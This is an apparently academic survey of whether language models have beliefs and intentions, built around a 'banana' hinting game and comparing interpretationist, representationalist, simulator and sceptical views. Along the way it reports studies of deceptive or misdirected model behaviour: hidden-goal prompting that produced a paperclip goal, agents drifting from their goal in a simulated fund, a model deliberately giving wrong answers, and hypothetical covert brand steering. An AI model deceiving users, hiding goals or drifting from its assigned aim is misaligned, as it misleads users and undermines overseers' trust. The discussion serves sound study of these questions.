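Smolin and Wilder quote a definition of this kind from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), who apply it to beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent whose many conversations in a day gradually lead to a party. Unless we credit the agent with the goal of holding a party, little connects the conversations or explains why the party happened.

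The conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious or intelligent, and it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and intentions (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024).

Critics think it is too broad, since it seems to include thermostats, as Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition does. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that we should treat a system as an agent that makes choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description does. For a thermostat, the mechanical description is simpler. List also treats a successful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

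Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the most serious objection is instability. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. In reply, they suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals, or that the varied behaviour may all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply risks being empty, because almost anything a chatbot writes could count as an attempt to please someone.

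Coding agents provide better evidence, because they often write a plan, follow it for many steps and revise it when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the goal, and that a typical agent starts each session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour may also come from a mix of influences, including training and several sets of instructions, with no clear order of priority.

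### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the second premise for beliefs. They gave 500 cases in each of three areas to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

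The researchers asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in matched sets of three, such as:

- Would you test this patient if you should test anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease?
- Would you take a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise?
- Would you test the patient if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm?

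A model that gives the patient a 25% chance of disease should answer yes to all three. For example, the bet would gain 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. If the bet paid only 2 points, it would lose 0.25 points on average, so the model should answer no.

The researchers then looked for a single number, z, that could explain all 16 answers about a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For the yes-or-no questions, they assumed that:

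logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers tested the idea by estimating z from a model's probability answers and using it to predict the model's decisions, then doing the reverse.

For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the method still worked well on a question style or subject area that the researchers had left out when fitting the equations. Weaker models often needed to be surer to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but the strongest model showed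 little of this inconsistency.

This is good evidence that leading models act on something like a consistent belief, at least in one-off decisions. It is much weaker evidence that they have intentions, because the prompts specified the goals. A risk calculator that compared a probability with a threshold would also have passed.

In a similar test for intentions, researchers could infer an agent's goal from the first half of a long task, then put an obstacle in its way and use the inferred goal to predict what it does next. These predictions would have to be more accurate than predicting that the agent will repeat its earlier actions, since research on goal drift suggests that agents sometimes do that.

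### Intentions as causes inside the network

A table could in principle list a language model's reply to every possible conversation, and a program that looked up its replies there would behave exactly like the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses such a table, based on an idea of the philosopher Ned Block, to show that a system could give deceptive answers without anything inside it that would reveal the deception.

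Theories of intention differ on the same example. Anyone who attributes intentions purely on the basis of behaviour has to say that the table has the same intentions as the model. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, can deny this, because they hold that an intention must be an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the right part in producing behaviour. On this view, a language model has intentions only if it contains such states, however well we can predict its behaviour without looking inside it.

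The words "the right part" matter because a representation can cause hints without the model trying to get anyone to say anything. For example, if researchers artificially strengthened a network's representation of bananas, the model might bring up yellow fruit in every conversation, and it would carry on after the user had said "banana".

According to List, an intention is the right kind of cause only if it makes a difference to the action, meaning that the agent would not have acted without it and would have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. A committee member's intention to vote yes meets this test, because it explains why the member's arm goes up at the right moment. The exact state of every neuron is too detailed to meet it, since the member could have had the same intention with slightly different neural activity.

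To satisfy a representationalist that a model intended the user to say "banana", researchers would need to find a state inside the network that:

- represents the user saying "banana", and not just bananas
- stops the hints when researchers remove it, and starts them when researchers add it to another conversation
- leads the model to try new hints when old ones fail
- stops driving the hints once the user has said the word

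The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to meeting the first two requirements, though only for a word the model itself was about to write. The experiments on Llama 3.1 70B's stored topic didn't test the last two requirements. The simulated investment fund showed that a model can name the right goal without following it.

Evidence of belief-like states is stronger than evidence of intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. But a record of where the pieces are is closer to a belief than to an intention.

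Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine every part of a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which researchers list the functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, then check which of those functions an internal state performs. However, it argues that the usual tools for examining networks can't do this reliably by themselves, and that researchers also need evidence from behaviour.

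### A character's intentions

A novelist can write a murderer's plans without planning a murder. *Simulators*, an essay by a writer known as Janus, applies a similar idea to language models, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbot dialogue as role-play. They reason that a network trained to continue stories has to keep track of what the characters want, and that post-training then favours one character, the helpful assistant. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, concludes that the network is still simulating, but now simulates only that character. If so, the intention to get the user to say "banana" belongs to the assistant character, not to the network.

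Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect evidence for a version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded a desire for paperclips, so the network probably gave the character a goal from stories in its training data.

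One reply is that post-training changes the network as well as selecting a character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue an unfinished message from a user, not answer it. In the message, the user planned to toss a coin and ask for a dice calculation if it landed heads, or for a program to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model gave "heads" 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of this test, it strongly favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

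But post-training may simply have taught the network that conversations usually contain harmless requests, which would explain why it predicts one here. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models behave much like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received an unformatted request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. If the network had strong goals of its own, we might expect to see them outside the chat format too.

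The comparison with an actor also has limits. Hamlet exists in a script that anyone can perform, and the actor has a life outside the theatre. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the assistant was a thin character at first, and developers have since added detail to it. The assistant's actions can also have real effects, unlike a killing on stage. If it has access to a bank account, it can spend real money. If nothing else in the system has a different aim, the intention matters just as much to the people affected, even if it is attributed only to the character.

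But something else in the system might have a different aim. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities and are unsure which is right. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals at all. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. For example, if developers trained a model to keep users talking, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The whole system would then work to hold the user's attention, even if none of its characters had that goal.

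### Weights, conversation or character

If a language model has an intention, it isn't obvious what "model" refers to. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and may produce hints about bananas in one and hints about apples in another. It would be strange to say that the weights intend both, just as we wouldn't say that a textbook intends what each reader does with it.

A single conversation is a better candidate for having intentions than the model across all its conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of asking a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next. During the chess game, the model tries to win and has no interest in poetry.

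Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's beliefs differ between conversations. They had two models write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the passages. An observer could often predict a model's decisions from its estimates in a different conversation, but usually did better with estimates from the same one. So a model's beliefs about a case depend partly on its weights and partly on the text of the conversation.

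The same assistant character appears in millions of conversations, and a single conversation can contain a story with several characters whose plans conflict. A long task can also involve more than one model. In the simulated fund, some models took over another model's run and continued its drift away from the goal. No single set of weights or character pursued the wrong goal throughout such a run. Only the whole run could have, if we count it as a single agent.

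People make choices, but we don't usually say that their brains do, even though their brains make the choices possible. Similarly, List attributes choices to the whole system of computer and software, not to the chip. This doesn't tell us whether the system lasts for one conversation or many.

What an intention belongs to may depend on where the goal is stored. It is most natural to attribute a goal from the prompt to the conversation, and a preference from training to the weights or to the character they reliably produce.

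### Bodies, stakes and borrowed goals

Sceptics think these questions wrongly assume that a language model is the kind of thing that can have intentions. They argue that an agent can intend something only if it has goals of its own, can act in the world, and has something at stake. A language model, they say, gets its goals from its instructions, has no body, and neither gains nor loses by what it does.

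Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review this debate in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and find no strong evidence of real agency in current models. They warn that people easily see intentions. In a classic experiment, participants watched simple shapes moving around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Fluent conversation creates an even stronger impression of intention, so that impression is poor evidence that a model has intentions.

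Freire and colleagues also warn against confusing intentionality with intention. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A map of a city has this property, but it doesn't intend to take anyone there. Some philosophers argue that a language model's sentences are about the world because they depend on internal states that correspond to it. Freire and colleagues reply that even if this is right, it doesn't show that the model produces those sentences intentionally.

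Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. They conclude that the outputs have no literal meaning. Someone who already accepts the second premise may find this convincing, but the conclusion can't then support the claim that models lack intentions, because it depends on that premise.

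The easiest objection to answer is that language models lack bodies. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing text. Some language models also control robots, and it would be odd if a model had no intentions until it was connected to a robotic arm.

People often adopt other people's goals. When an employee sets out to finish a report the boss has asked for, we still say that the employee intends to finish it. But the employee usually has further reasons, such as wanting to keep the job, and could refuse. A model's tendency to follow instructions might play the same role as those reasons, and models do refuse some requests. Whether this is similar enough to count as intending depends on how much of the employee's motivation we think an intention requires.

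The claim that nothing is at stake for a language model can mean different things. The talk abstract *Does anything matter to an LLM?* asks whether models are agents that can evaluate their own actions as successes or failures. A coding agent does something like this when it runs a test, detects that it failed and tries again. A sceptic can reply that the failure matters only to the user. If "matters" means that the agent would feel bad about failing, the objection is about consciousness, which interpretationists and List regard as a separate question.

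List also answers the complaint that chatbots act only when someone prompts them. A hibernating animal is inactive for months but is still an agent when awake, and a drone guarding a coastline for weeks might respond to threats that nobody had described to it. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether AI systems have beliefs and similar stable states is "largely an empirical matter". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that an accurate internal map of the world may help a network predict text, so training could produce one even though nobody asked for it.

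This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the training method rules out intentions in advance. But experiments can settle the matter only between people who agree on what to look for. Someone who thinks intentions require a living body would not change their mind even if researchers found a perfect representation of a goal in a model.

### Two unknowns and one action

Even people who agree on a definition of intention may find it hard to tell whether a language model meets it. Smith and colleagues, who follow Dennett's approach, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two usually lets us infer the third. A dog that wants food and runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. A good first guess is that an animal wants to eat, avoid danger or mate. With a language model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its desires, and many combinations of the two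 would explain the same action.

Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. It may have believed it was Gemini and tried to mislead the user, or believed it was Qwen and answered honestly. The researchers favour the second explanation because it was very hard to get the model to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect, so the model was probably not just obeying its instructions. The original prompt was meant to make the model lie, but it may have changed the model's beliefs instead.

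People's actions often reveal that they don't believe what they say, as when someone says the ice is safe but won't step onto it. A language model in an ordinary chat has few ways to act against its words, because it only writes text. If it contradicts itself, it isn't clear which statement better reflects what it believes. Agents with tools can act against what they say, but Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic tasks has more possible explanations.

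A third difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet, or because whining has led to playtime before. One test is whether the dog stops whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

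What a model says next sometimes helps show whether it intended to deceive. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to obstruct the user. A model that meant to deceive the user would not have revealed this. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model faced a conflict between refusing and following the instruction to reply with a letter.

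Researchers can make the problem easier by fixing one of the unknowns, such as the model's goal. Smolin and Wilder stated the payoffs in the prompt, so they could focus on what the model believed. The banana game also supplies a goal, but GPT-4's beliefs are unclear. It may have taken the user to be a willing player in a guessing game, in which case it wasn't trying to manipulate anyone.

### What each side would say about "banana"

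Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, suggests asking whether a chatbot converses for a reason, as people do. A person might ask a question, for example, because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. In the banana game, the obvious reason would be that the model wants the user to say the word and believes a hint will help. The four positions treat that explanation differently.

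| Position | Did the model intend the user to say "banana"? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Yes, because this goal predicts which hints it gives and when it stops | Hints that continue after the user has said the word |
| Representationalist | Only if an internal state representing that outcome guides the hints | Removing the state without affecting the hints |
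| Simulator theorist | The character did, and the network only produced the character | Signs of the same goal in text outside the character's part |
| Sceptic | No, it carried out the intention of whoever wrote the instructions | Goals of its own, and something at stake for it |

Some of these answers are compatible. An interpretationist can accept that the intention belongs to a character, since taking the intentional stance toward the character may give the best predictions. A representationalist can agree if the network contains a state that represents the character's goal and guides its hints.

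Changing the example shows how these views differ. If the lookup table gave the same hints, a strict interpretationist would still attribute an intention to it, but a representationalist would not. If the user asked the model to stop playing and it kept steering the conversation towards fruit, the goal would no longer seem to belong only to the character in the game.

The sceptic's answer is most convincing when a person chose the word. Suppose instead that developers rewarded a shopping assistant for sales, and it learned to steer users towards one brand without anyone choosing that brand or noticing. The sceptic could not trace the intention to anyone's instructions, and would have to call the steering a learned reflex. Researchers could test that claim by blocking the assistant's usual methods and seeing whether it found new ones.
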